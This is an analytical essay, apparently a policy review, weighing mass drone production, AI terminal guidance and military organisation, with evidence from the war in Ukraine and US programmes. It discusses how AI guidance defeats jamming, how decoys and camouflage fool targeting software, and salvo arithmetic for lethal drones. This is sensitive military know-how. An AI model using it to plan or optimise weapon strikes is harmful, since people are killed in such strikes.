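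Mandle's point about outcomes has also become harder to defend. From late 2025 Ukraine used large numbers of drones with ranges of 30 to 200 kilometres against Russian supply vehicles. The drones cost a few thousand dollars each and use AI guidance to home in on targets despite jamming. Analysts counted 130 such strikes in May 2026, and that month Russia suffered its first net monthly loss of territory in years. In *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary for the Singapore research institute RSIS, Wong Yee Fay credits the campaign with tilting the war towards Ukraine.

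The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that the drones caused the change, and 130 vehicles is a small number for an army of that size. The drones needed both the range to reach the supply roads and the guidance to survive jamming, so the campaign isn't evidence that software matters more than hardware.

Mandle's article offers uncertain support for putting hardware first, because its prediction about drones depends mostly on software. Mandle expects drones to become revolutionary if they gain full autonomy, since swarms could then act faster than weapons under human control.

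### Cheap mass and Lanchester's square law

Davis's case for cheap drones starts with price. An army can buy more than 130 FPV drones for the cost of one Javelin anti-tank missile, so even if only one in ten succeeds, the drones have 13 times the effect. The comparison leaves out the crews needed for 130 flights. It also treats an FPV hit as equal to a Javelin hit, but Bronk reports that many Ukrainian commanders still prize guided missiles because they respond faster and knock out vehicles more reliably.

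A low success rate also leaves room for software to improve results. If a guidance module raised the rate from one in ten to three in ten, the same 130 airframes would produce 39 hits. By the formula in the first section, the module would be worth buying if it cost less than twice as much as the airframe.

Some mathematics appears to favour numbers more heavily. During the First World War Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, modelled two forces that shoot at each other continuously with aimed fire. The losses on one side depend on how many enemies are firing and how effective each of them is. It follows that the fighting strength of a force is

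effectiveness × number²

Under Lanchester's square law, numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also loses a smaller share of itself to each enemy shot. Suppose 200 tanks meet 100 identical ones. Their strengths are the squares of their numbers, 40,000 and 10,000. The larger force wins with about 173 tanks left, because the difference, 30,000, is roughly 173². To fight to a draw, the smaller force would need tanks four times as effective. Software that doubled each tank's effectiveness would help only as much as having 41 percent more tanks, since 1.41² is about 2.

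Advocates of production could hardly ask for a better result, but it does not carry over to one-way drones. Davis applies the law only to the short period when troops gather to take or hold a position. Drones arrive in salvos, like anti-ship missiles, and for salvos Davis uses the equations of Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain. In simplified form,

hits = (weapons sent × accuracy) − accurate weapons intercepted

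Suppose a ship can stop ten accurate drones at once. An attacker sends 20, of which half are accurate, and scores no hits. The attacker could score ten hits either by sending 40 or by fitting guidance that makes all 20 accurate. Doubling the number of drones therefore has the same effect as doubling their accuracy, and numbers lose the extra weight that the square law gives them. Because no drone hits until more than ten accurate ones arrive, a modest improvement in either can also turn a complete failure into a success.

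Davis concludes from the two models that an army still has to concentrate to seize ground, but that its soldiers must gather quickly and then scatter again because concentrating within reach of cheap drones gets them killed.

### Stocks, factories and the speed of copying

In a long war, the side that can keep replacing its losses has an advantage. Hammes argues that since 1750, wars between healthy major powers have ended in economic exhaustion, from the Seven Years War to the Second World War. The National's *West poorly equipped for future drone wars* (2025) summarised a British report by Robert Tollast that urged politicians to treat drones as a basic supply "akin to munitions or fuel".

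Feldmann and Keselman estimate that, under full mobilisation, Chinese civilian manufacturers could retool in under a year to make a billion armed drones annually, using less than 1 percent of the country's assembly capacity and less than 5 percent of its battery output. With similar mobilisation, they think the United States could reach a million a year within 12 months, ten million in the third year and 100 million by the fifth, although batteries and circuit boards would be hard to supply.

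The proposed budget is tight. If all $30 billion went to buying 100 million drones, each could cost at most $300, and four motors at the authors' estimate of $30 each would take up $120 of that.

At the Chinese scale of output, there would be too few people to fly the drones. A billion drones a year is about 2.7 million a day. Even if a crew of four could fly ten drones a day, China would need more than a million crew members. Autonomy software would therefore become more valuable as factories produced more. Feldmann and Keselman seem to accept something like this, since they want to combine mass production with shared, modular code that can give a drone a new function through an update.

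The better argument for building factories first is about timing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, finds that software-only AI tools are simpler to build and scale than autonomous drones. Mass-producing the drones would require a huge expansion of manufacturing and substitutes for Chinese parts, and those substitutes do not yet exist. Starting after a major war had begun might be too late. If an army can catch up in software during a war but not in manufacturing, it makes sense to spend on factories in peacetime.

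A lead in software may also be short-lived. Davis reports that the two sides in Ukraine have often adapted to each other's innovations in electronic warfare in less than 12 weeks. But the same pace of change also makes stockpiles outdated. At 12 weeks a cycle, a reserve built over two years would include drones more than eight cycles old. A software update could renew some of them, but others would need new radios or cameras. The Hudson Institute therefore argues for flexible production lines as well as higher output, so that a factory can switch between missiles, drones and decoys as the threat changes.

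Ukraine's record in 2026 is another reason not to assume that more drones bring better results. Its procurement agency ordered four times as many drones as in the previous year, according to h.ua's *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026). Yet the number of Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones each month stayed between about 26,000 and 34,000 from January to September, with no clear upward trend. The comparison is loose, because orders may not match deliveries and the army also gets drones from other sources. Still, if the main shortage had been of airframes, casualties should have risen as more arrived. Trained crews may have been scarcer, or Russian soldiers may have become harder to find in the open.

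## The case that organisation decides what either is worth

A third group of writers treats hardware and software as complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is good. They think a military's ability to absorb new equipment limits the value of both, and they build on cases like Ukraine's. If Ukraine was short of trained crews in 2026, still more airframes would have added little until more people could fly them, and better software would have helped only the crews that used it. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes the bluntest claim, that adoption will determine whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI race.

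The earlier formula for a guidance module assumed that every crew uses the module. Suppose instead that an army fits one to every drone, but only a share u of flights use it, because the other crews distrust it or never learned how. In the same notation, the module lowers the cost of each engagement when

m/a < u(s′/s − 1)

A software module that doubles the success rate of a $500 airframe is worth up to $500 per airframe if every crew uses it, but only $100 on average if one crew in five does, even though the code and the airframe are the same. Hardware also loses value when it goes unused. If a unit flies only half the drones it receives, each one it flies has effectively cost twice its price.

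People matter to s as well as to u. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), former US Army aviation officer Jake Steckler quotes an analyst who attributes at least 80 percent of a drone mission's success to the pilot's skill. That figure is no more meaningful than the Cyber Innovation Hub's 80 percent for software, for the same reason.

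### Adoption-capacity theory

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later held a senior Pentagon post on emerging capabilities, set out the best-known theory of this kind in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argued that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit.

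Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, explained how to judge the financial and organisational requirements of an innovation. The financial requirement depends on the hardware's unit cost and on whether the technology has civilian uses, because commercial demand helps it spread. The organisational requirement depends on whether the innovation disrupts what the force regards as its main task, or threatens the status of its elite, such as an air force's fighter pilots. A rich and successful military can therefore afford an innovation and still fail to adopt it.

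His main example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but its admirals had made their careers on battleships and at first saw carriers as a source of spotter planes for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy this use and failed, even though everyone could by then see that it was better.

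Cheap drones fit the theory well. They use commercial parts, so almost any military can afford them, but they threaten pilots' livelihoods. In 2016 the commander of the US Army's aviation centre, Major General Michael Lundy, argued against investing in more drones. Steckler quotes him as saying, "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms."

The theory gives no single answer for AI, as Horowitz acknowledged. Programs are easy to copy once written, so commercial AI might spread quickly and narrow the gap between armies. But if the most useful military programs come from defence research, or need more computing power than most countries can afford, the leaders would pull further ahead. He also wrote in 2018 that no use of AI yet amounted to a military innovation, by which he meant a major change in how a force fights. Although he is the leading theorist of organisation,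 he has since become bolder about the technology and evidently does not consider it a minor matter. In CFR's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he said recent wars show that "a change in the character of warfare has occurred" and called the new era one of "precise mass".

### Diffusion and invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *The Innovation Fallacy*, argues that the countries that gain most from a technological revolution are those that spread the new technology through their economies, whoever invented it. In the late nineteenth century the United States did not make the world's most sophisticated machinery, yet by 1907 its factories had more than twice as much machine power per worker as those of Britain or Germany. Ding credits common standards, such as those for screw threads, and technical schools that trained many competent engineers rather than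 a small elite.

This was an argument about economic growth. In testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Ding (2023) accepted that assessments centred on innovation may rightly come first for military power. But he had already co-written a paper that applied the diffusion argument to the military. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) treated AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, one that keeps improving, finds uses almost everywhere and brings its full benefits only when other things change to fit it. Factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, which took until the 1920s, about fifty years after the first industrial dynamos.

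Ding and Dafoe expect a similar delay for military AI, perhaps until the 2050s. They get that date by adding electricity's timetable to the start of the deep-learning boom, and they accept that adoption may be getting faster. AI already speeds up American targeting in Iran, so some uses have arrived sooner. Ding and Dafoe would probably reply that one successful application is not yet a general change.

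They also dispute that commercial AI will narrow the gap between armies, arguing that it favours militaries that can draw on a broad civilian base of engineers and firms. Before 1914 the Russian military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and the war cut off imported parts such as transformers. At the Battle of Tannenberg, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans had access to detailed Russian orders and took 100,000 prisoners.

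To check whether Russia was simply backward, Ding and Dafoe compare submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills, and find that Russia came much closer to Britain. The German diesel engines in Russian submarines weaken this comparison, and the paper has only this one historical case. Still, Russia's experience counts against the view that organisation decides everything. Its military wanted the technology, paid for it and trained people to use it, but fell short because the industry behind it was weak. Feldmann and Keselman, who want to build factories first, could therefore cite Tannenberg too.

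### Eight barriers in the US military

Steckler builds on Horowitz and Ding. He sorts the factors that slow the US military's adoption of autonomous drones into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight.

His fullest example, which concerns culture, is the Army's pairing of Apache attack helicopters with drones. The Army tried this in Iraq in 2006, and the colonel in charge said it raised the share of successful missions from 80 percent to as much as 95. From 2014 the Army put Apaches and RQ-7 Shadow drones under one command, but it treated the drone as an extra sensor for the helicopter pilot. Some units soon began going to war without their Shadows. The Army still kept the scheme until 2025, by which time it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion,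 partly for the squadron's commitment to the idea.

Culture explains only part of this. The Shadow was an ageing aircraft that took a long time to launch and could not fly in winds an Apache could handle, and its link to the helicopter's cockpit worked poorly. Steckler discusses these faults under integration, but they are also faults in the machine, and a better drone might have won the pilots over.

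Two officials who worked on Replicator blame bureaucracy for much of its trouble. The programme had no budget line of its own, so it depended on the armed services' money and contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands, most of them Switchblades at roughly $100,000 each. Steckler uses the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, as an example of the role of politics. The Air Force has wanted to retire it for more than a decade and would rather spend the money on a drone better suited to jamming, but congressional committees have repeatedly refused.

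Testing can outlast a weapon's usefulness. The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew in 2013, a year after the contract, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to give it up in 2024. Integration, in Steckler's sense, means getting units to use and trust what they receive. In 2024, during the fighting with the Houthis, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based update because of doubts about using it in combat, so u was zero for that ship. Oversight covers the approvals that people must give before a weapon fires. Pilots recall waiting five minutes for them in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

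The list also includes technical and industrial problems, though neither kind is really organisational. US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, and the small processors on cheap drones limit what the onboard software can do. Makers of uncrewed ships compete with builders of AI data centres for engines from the same Caterpillar production lines. Advocates of software and of factories have stressed these obstacles all along.

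Steckler would keep some of the barriers. The Switchblade did badly in Ukraine partly because its initial testing had not prepared it for such heavy jamming, yet in May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 percent. Skipping tests gets a drone to the troops sooner, but if it fails, fewer troops will want to use the next one.

### What a major war would change

In a total war with an equal such as China, Steckler expects political obstacles to be among the first to give way, followed closely by bureaucratic ones. Within weeks of Pearl Harbor, the United States set up a board to direct war production. Commanders would cling to familiar weapons at first, but change once they saw the consequences. Testing would speed up, though equipment would still have to meet a minimum safety standard. Steckler expects oversight to loosen less, because leaders seem unlikely to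 give up their authority over the use of force soon.

Money and talent would solve some technical problems but perhaps not the hardest. American labour would stay expensive, and the United States would still lack its own supply of batteries, rare earths and older types of chip. Integrating new equipment into a military would also remain slow. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, but the first arrived in August 2024, and Ukrainian pilots needed several more months to fly them consistently, even though their country was fighting for its survival.

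On this forecast, war removes much of the habit and procedure but not the shortages of parts. Organisation would matter most in peacetime and in the opening phase of a war, before anyone has had time to reform. In a long war, production would become the scarce input again. But a war that does not threaten the country itself may leave its bureaucracy largely intact. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan waited years for mine-resistant vehicles despite urgent requests, and Steckler writes that hundreds died because of the delays.

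### Ukraine's short loop

Ukraine's military faces fewer of these barriers. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, which covers the period up to about 2024, attributes much of the country's speed to direct contact between engineers and soldiers. Companies send engineers to workshops near the front, and some work from repair vans. The engineers watch their products in combat, hear what went wrong and change the design.

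Delta, the digital map described earlier, grew out of the same kind of contact. Its official rival, Dzvin, was meant to offer similar functions to the same army, but bureaucracy and corruption hampered it. The armed forces formally introduced Dzvin in 2022, and it never came into wide use. This contrast is some of the better evidence for the organisational view. Delta may also have been the better program, but if so, the volunteers' close contact with its users is a likely reason. Volunteers also wrote Kropyva, an artillery program, in 2014, and it is now the main fire-control system in 90 to 95 percent of Ukrainian artillery units.

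The state has since tried to make this way of working permanent. Brave1, a government body founded in 2023, gives grants to defence start-ups and helps them test prototypes with military units. Steckler reports that Ukraine can now test and approve a drone in as little as two weeks, down from one to two years. Asked about the risk of faulty equipment, a soldier told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That policy is sensible when a drone costs $500, but it would be ruinous for a fighter jet. Organisation therefore affects what hardware is worth, but cheap hardware also makes a fast organisation possible.

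In March 2026 Ukraine opened battlefield data to partners for training AI models. Partners can learn from it much of what Ukrainian developers know about how targets look, but it doesn't give them engineers near the front, and it soon goes out of date. The programme could also test how much the short loop between developers and the front matters. If foreign firms with the data but no presence at the front build models as good as Ukraine's, the loop matters less than its advocates believe.

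Other countries may find the loop hard to copy. A 2024 study for Ukraine's digital ministry, which CSIS cites, counted more than 307,000 software and IT specialists in the country. Ding considers this sort of broad skill base decisive. Ukraine's organisation was not always open to new ideas, however. Its senior leaders at first resisted both FPV and fibre-optic drones, and CSIS found no long-term strategy for military AI.

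Russia is harder to explain. Executives in Ukraine's defence industry told CSIS that Russian forces once took a month or more to answer a Ukrainian innovation and may now need only two or three days. Those executives have an interest in emphasising the threat. But if they are even roughly right, a much larger and more hierarchical army has also learned to adapt quickly, and the pressure of war may matter more than how an army is organised.

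### The Autonomous Warfare Command

American officials now accept much of this diagnosis. In October 2026 Colonel Michael Penn, the commander of a new drone unit, said that US forces adapt new technology more slowly than their enemies. He said the goal was "adaptation dominance" and "not just about buying 1,000 drones", as Brandi Vincent reported in *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy* (2026). *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026), an article from the US Army War College, also argues that American purchasing cannot keep up with how fast China and Russia adapt. Battlefield evidence supports the claim about Russia, but the claim about China rests on the close ties between its industry and its armed forces, which have not fought a major war for decades.

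The biggest change came on 30 September 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of a separate armed service. He said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt". *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a four-star officer will lead the command, which will both buy and use drones. The military services will also create careers for specialists in autonomous systems.

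A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command. Its leaders set the deadlines in a memo of 30 November, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). They were to send the services instructions on the new career fields by 4 December and consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December. The Pentagon is to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach an initial capability by 1 October. If Congress does not pass the necessary law, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

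The plan addresses some of the complaints about Replicator, which had to work through the services' contracts and committees. It also gives drone specialists a career that does not depend on helicopter pilots' approval, which Horowitz's theory suggests should help. But central control does not guarantee speed. Steckler points out that a single office has run the F-35 fighter programme for three services since 2001, with more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in extra costs. Infantry and aviation units outside the new command would still have to learn to fight alongside its drones.

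Hegseth took the project's name from the battle of 1415 in which English archers with longbows beat a larger French army. Vincent notes that France went on to win the war. The longbow is better evidence for the value of organisation than for the value of new technology, because an archer needed years of practice to use one well.

### What would count against this view

The strong form of the organisational view competes with the other two. Horowitz writes that the impact of new technology depends "much more" on how organisations adopt it than on the technology itself. If so, two armies with the same drones but different training and command should differ more in their results than two similarly trained and commanded armies with different drones. Nobody has made that comparison properly. The Apache trial in Iraq compared helicopters alone with helicopters plus drones, so what looks like a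 success for better teamwork also involved a change in hardware.

The weaker form of the argument is only that organisation determines when the other views hold. If crews are trained and trust their equipment, the next dollar should go to whichever is scarcer, airframes or software. Otherwise, neither purchase will add much. Most of the evidence supports this version, which an advocate of software or of factories could accept without giving up anything important.

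Either form becomes circular if analysts infer how well an army absorbed a new drone from whether the drone succeeded. A related problem is which measure to use. When Horowitz applied the theory to terrorist groups, he used a group's age to measure how rigid it was. Critics in H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, argued that its size would be a better guide. Different measures can give different predictions, so a fair test requires choosing one beforehand. For drones, it might be the number of trained crews per hundred airframes, or the days between a soldier's complaint and a fix.

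One recent case counts against the strong form of the organisational view. In summer 2025 a company called SpektreWorks, with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million Pentagon contract for the LUCAS, an attack drone reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later, according to Steckler, even though the Pentagon's culture and bureaucracy had hardly changed. Defenders of the view can point out that the contract came through a special programme for rapid purchases, but that programme had existed since 2022, and a simple, proven design probably helped at least as much.

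The new American command will provide more evidence. If by late 2027 it has its powers, crews and career paths but units are still waiting for motors and batteries, production will have been the limit. If the drones arrive but stay in storage, as some of the Shadows did, the limit will have been organisation.

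## How much AI guidance adds to a drone: the evidence from Ukraine

The formulas in the earlier sections used invented numbers for a drone's success rate with and without a guidance module. The war in Ukraine is the main source of real figures, and the best-known estimate comes from Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 study for CSIS. Bondar reported that autonomous navigation, which includes terminal guidance, raises the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. If that is right, adding a part costing $100 or less to a drone can produce as many additional successes as about four extra drones without it.

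### What happens when the link fails

FPV missions fail when terrain blocks the signal or when it is jammed, sometimes by the pilot's own side. Bondar gives two other reasons. The pilot has to fly by hand, under stress, with a picture that can arrive two or three seconds late. A target that moves across the drone's path is also hard to hit, even with a perfect link.

Terminal guidance works best against portable jammers, which protect one valuable object within 200 to 300 metres, rather than those that blanket much larger areas. The TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to Velhan in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. The pilot can therefore lock on to the target before the drone enters the jammed zone, or before it drops behind a treeline and the signal fades.

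A pilot who loses the link before finding a target gets much less help, because the module has nothing to follow. One widely used system, the VGI-9, partly solves this with a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed area.

This suggests splitting the flight in two. Let r be the share of drones that get close enough for the pilot to lock on to a target, and q the share of those that then reach it. The success rate is

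s = r × q

Terminal guidance raises q and does little for r, so the success rate can never exceed r, however good the software.

Bondar's figure of 75 percent success for guided drones therefore requires at least 75 percent of them to get within reach of a target. If unguided drones got that far just as often and only 15 percent succeeded, their pilots were losing at least four out of five of those drones in the last few hundred metres. This could happen where every worthwhile target has its own jammer. But *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, describes different conditions. The head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in 2024 that the Russians were jamming along the front line, so that drones lost contact soon after launch. Another manufacturer said in May 2025 that crews struggled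 to get quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target at all. In such conditions r is low, so a guidance module can't do much.

One possible explanation is that some of Bondar's interviewees counted only drones that had already locked on. Their figure would then be closer to q than to s.

### How far to trust the CSIS figures

Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Nobody ran a controlled trial. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on the figures, which is some evidence for them, since people who fly drones every day know roughly how many they lose. But people in one industry also repeat each other's numbers, and some of the interviewees sell the product. Bondar has since said, in Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, that she suspects marketing drives much of what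 people say about AI in Ukrainian drones.

Bondar's estimate that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed also doesn't quite match her own ranges, which imply a gain of between 3.5 times (from 20 percent to 70) and 8 times (from 10 percent to 80). Her estimate is roughly right only for a force that starts with a 20 percent success rate.

The benefit of AI guidance depends on how skilled the pilot already is. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, whereas highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. If guidance takes everyone to 70 or 80 percent, an expert's success rate rises by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. Ordinary pilots benefit most, which fits Bondar's finding that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in a day or less. An army that has few experts, or is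 losing them, should therefore value the guidance module more than an army with many.

Bondar also reports that crews with guided drones often need one or two per target instead of eight or nine. This probably restates the finding about success rates rather than adding separate evidence. At a success rate of s, a crew needs 1/s drones per target on average, so eight or nine drones per target corresponds to a success rate of 11 to 13 percent.

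A successful strike does not always destroy the target. Operators say guided drones hit within a "reasonable" radius, meaning they will probably strike the tank or the trench, but not necessarily its weakest point. A pilot can nudge a VGI-9 towards thinner armour in the last moments only if the link is good. If we assume, purely for illustration, that 80 percent of piloted hits disable a vehicle but only 50 percent of guided hits do, guidance raises the share of drones that disable a vehicle from 12 percent to 37.5 percent. That gain is still large, but it is about threefold, compared with fivefold for hits alone.

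### Ten out of ten, and ten out of twenty

Most of the other figures come from The Fourth Law and its customers. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 percent in preliminary results. Velhan, citing *Le Monde*, gives two more results for the TFL-1. In the first test, all ten launches hit, including some at targets hidden from the pilot's radio signal, and the unit ordered 30 more modules. The 412th Nemesis Brigade then bought 100 and used them in combat. One of its pilots said that roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded.

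Both samples are tiny, but they can still be compared with Bondar's range. If the true success rate were 75 percent, ten hits in a row would happen about one time in 18, so the test result is lucky but unremarkable. Ten or fewer hits out of 20, as in combat, would happen about one time in 70, so the combat rate in that brigade at that time was probably below 75 percent. The crews were new to the system and may have improved since. If Nemesis pilots had previously hit at the usual rate of 10 to 15 percent, then hitting half the time more than tripled their success rate. But their earlier rate is unknown, and if they already hit half the time, the module added nothing.

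Azhnyuk claims much larger gains in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), saying that a large lead in AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective". Higher success rates alone can't produce a gain that large, because a force that starts at 15 percent can improve its rate by a factor of 6.7 at most. The rest has to come from other changes, chiefly one person controlling many drones. Azhnyuk's hope of multiplying Ukraine's FPV forces by 100 also depends on such changes, and he concedes that there is no sign yet of full autonomy being deployed on a mass scale.

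Some other impressive percentages measure different things. Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German firm Lancelot Systems, says its model identifies Russian vehicles with over 80 percent certainty. That figure is the model's confidence in its label for an image, and the label can be wrong even when the confidence is high. After a correct identification, the drone still has to complete most of its flight.

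### From a failed first wave to 10,000 Hornets

Soldiers' choice of equipment is indirect evidence of how useful it is, and in some ways better evidence than interviews, because crews tend to stop using equipment that doesn't help them.

Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the Ukrainian developer Twist Robotics, dates the first large-scale use of AI-guided drones to March 2024. Interest had collapsed by June because a company had been selling cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, crews configured them poorly, and the military concluded that AI guidance did not work. Sakharchuk competes with that company, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* also reports that soldiers who had paid for upgrades and been disappointed were unwilling to pay again.

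In 2024 Ukraine began buying roughly 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, a small order compared with its output of nearly 2 million drones. In June 2025 Stepanenko found that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. That changed soon after. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and to the spring of 2026 for fixed-wing drones that attack supply lines. By October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were flying The Fourth Law's own guided drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, according to NPR.

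Fibre-optic drones, which avoid jamming without any AI, now make up 70 percent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*. This casts doubt on Axe's stronger claim that AI guidance has largely solved the problem of jamming, at least for short-range drones. Crews would probably not accept the nuisance of a cable if a $70 module had made it unnecessary.

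The evidence for longer-range drones is stronger. Ukrainian forces launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), a report for the defence publisher Janes. The Hornet is a loitering munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded as Project Eagle. Most of the strikes used the company's AI guidance. These figures come from a single defence source, but they imply that Ukraine used as many AI-capable drones of one model in a summer as it had ordered of all AI-capable models in 2024.

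Guidance suits the Hornet better than a $500 quadcopter. A pilot's radio link is hard to maintain over the distances the Hornet flies, and no cable reaches that far. Stepanenko reports that the manufacturer who complained about quadcopters in May 2025 also said terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones. The price of the airframe also matters, as the calculation below shows.

There is no public figure for how often Hornets hit their targets. Dividing the 130 strikes on supply vehicles that analysts counted in May 2026 by the 10,000 launches would not give a hit rate. The two figures cover different months, other drones carried out some of the strikes, Hornets also attack targets other than vehicles, and analysts can count only the strikes they learn about.

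### Where guidance still fails

The most common complaint has been that AI guidance handles moving targets poorly. Makers advertise high target speeds, such as 80 kilometres an hour for the VGI-9, but a pilot with Ukraine's 110th Brigade told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that the technology was "raw" and did badly with targets such as a vehicle driving over uneven ground. This is partly because simpler tracking software follows a patch of the image. When a truck passes under trees, the patch changes and the drone can lose the target. The Fourth Law's newer software is designed to recognise the truck itself, in or out of shadow. NPR watched one of the company's drones follow a moving car on a dirt road with nobody touching the controls. That is progress, but the car was in an open field and driven by a cooperating company employee.

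Clutter also causes errors. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, says trees confuse the software and that it can mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. Combat footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 locking on to an armoured vehicle and then swerving at the last moment into a heap of debris.

In terminal guidance a person picks the target, so a decoy such as an inflatable tank has to fool the pilot. If it does, the software will fly the drone into it. Decoys and disguises become a problem for the software once it recognises targets itself. After Ukraine's Spiderweb attack on its bombers, Russia put tyres and fresh paint on aircraft so that they would no longer match the images in a drone's memory. Bondar thinks AI can recognise targets through some camouflage that deceives people. But an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces reports in Euromaidan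 Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that the software regularly missed tanks that sharp-eyed pilots could see in battlefield tests. Both can be true of different programs and scenes, but the officer's account is based on actual tests.

Bad weather and poor cameras limit drones in ways that software updates cannot fully fix. In a trial in western Ukraine, a V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that costs about a million dollars, photographed a parked car from every side and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which set off to find the car. Light rain blurred the attack drone's lens, and it wandered off course for some 20 minutes before correcting itself. A cheap camera may also capture a vehicle in only a few pixels, from which better software can extract almost nothing more, and a good thermal camera is expensive.

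Guided flights may succeed more often partly because crews save guidance for easier targets. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian technology group Dignitas, says that AI targeting works best 40 to 120 kilometres away, against fixed, valuable targets such as radars, and that crews generally avoid it at the front. Volkov says it is most useful when a target is already burning. In one attack on a hidden vehicle near Kharkiv, his unit turned the AI on only after the first hit.

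This alone could produce a figure like Bondar's. Suppose that pilots hit 60 percent of parked vehicles and 10 percent of moving ones, and that a module changes neither rate. If crews switch it on for parked vehicles and off for moving ones, guided flights will succeed six times as often as unguided ones. The bias could also run the other way, since a good module would look poor if crews used it only where jamming was worst. A Russian security source quoted in the Janes report says that most Ukrainian drones attacking Russia now follow pre-programmed routes, but that operators still control some of those sent against the most valuable targets, so people may be keeping control of the hardest long-range missions.

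Max Makarchuk, head of AI at the state defence-technology body Brave1, said in 2025 that the percentage of drones hitting their targets was constantly decreasing. If the hit rate falls less for guided drones than for piloted ones, this decline makes a guidance module more valuable. Bondar's starting point of 10 to 20 percent may also now be too high.

### Interceptors, and drones that choose for themselves

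Ukraine also uses AI guidance against drones, mainly the Iranian-designed Shaheds that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities. SkyFall, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, trained its software on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions. In a demonstration, the software detected a replica Shahed long before the pilot could have. The pilot flew closer, set the interceptor to follow it, let go of the controls, and pressed a button for the final attack. Varenikova (2026), in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*, reports that SkyFall's interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November 2025, among thousands of interceptions overall.

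So AI helped with a few percent of SkyFall's interceptions at most, and human pilots carried out the rest without it. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that another company, MaXon, had automated 95 percent of the interception process. He was describing the share of steps the machine performs, which doesn't show how often it hits the target.

The best argument for AI here is that it could let each pilot handle more interceptors. SkyFall says it can build 50,000 interceptors a month, and that training enough skilled pilots, who are on duty around the clock, is harder. That would make pilots the scarce input, so software that let one pilot supervise several interceptors would be very valuable even if it didn't improve accuracy. This software is still being tested, and for now each pilot handles one mission at a time.

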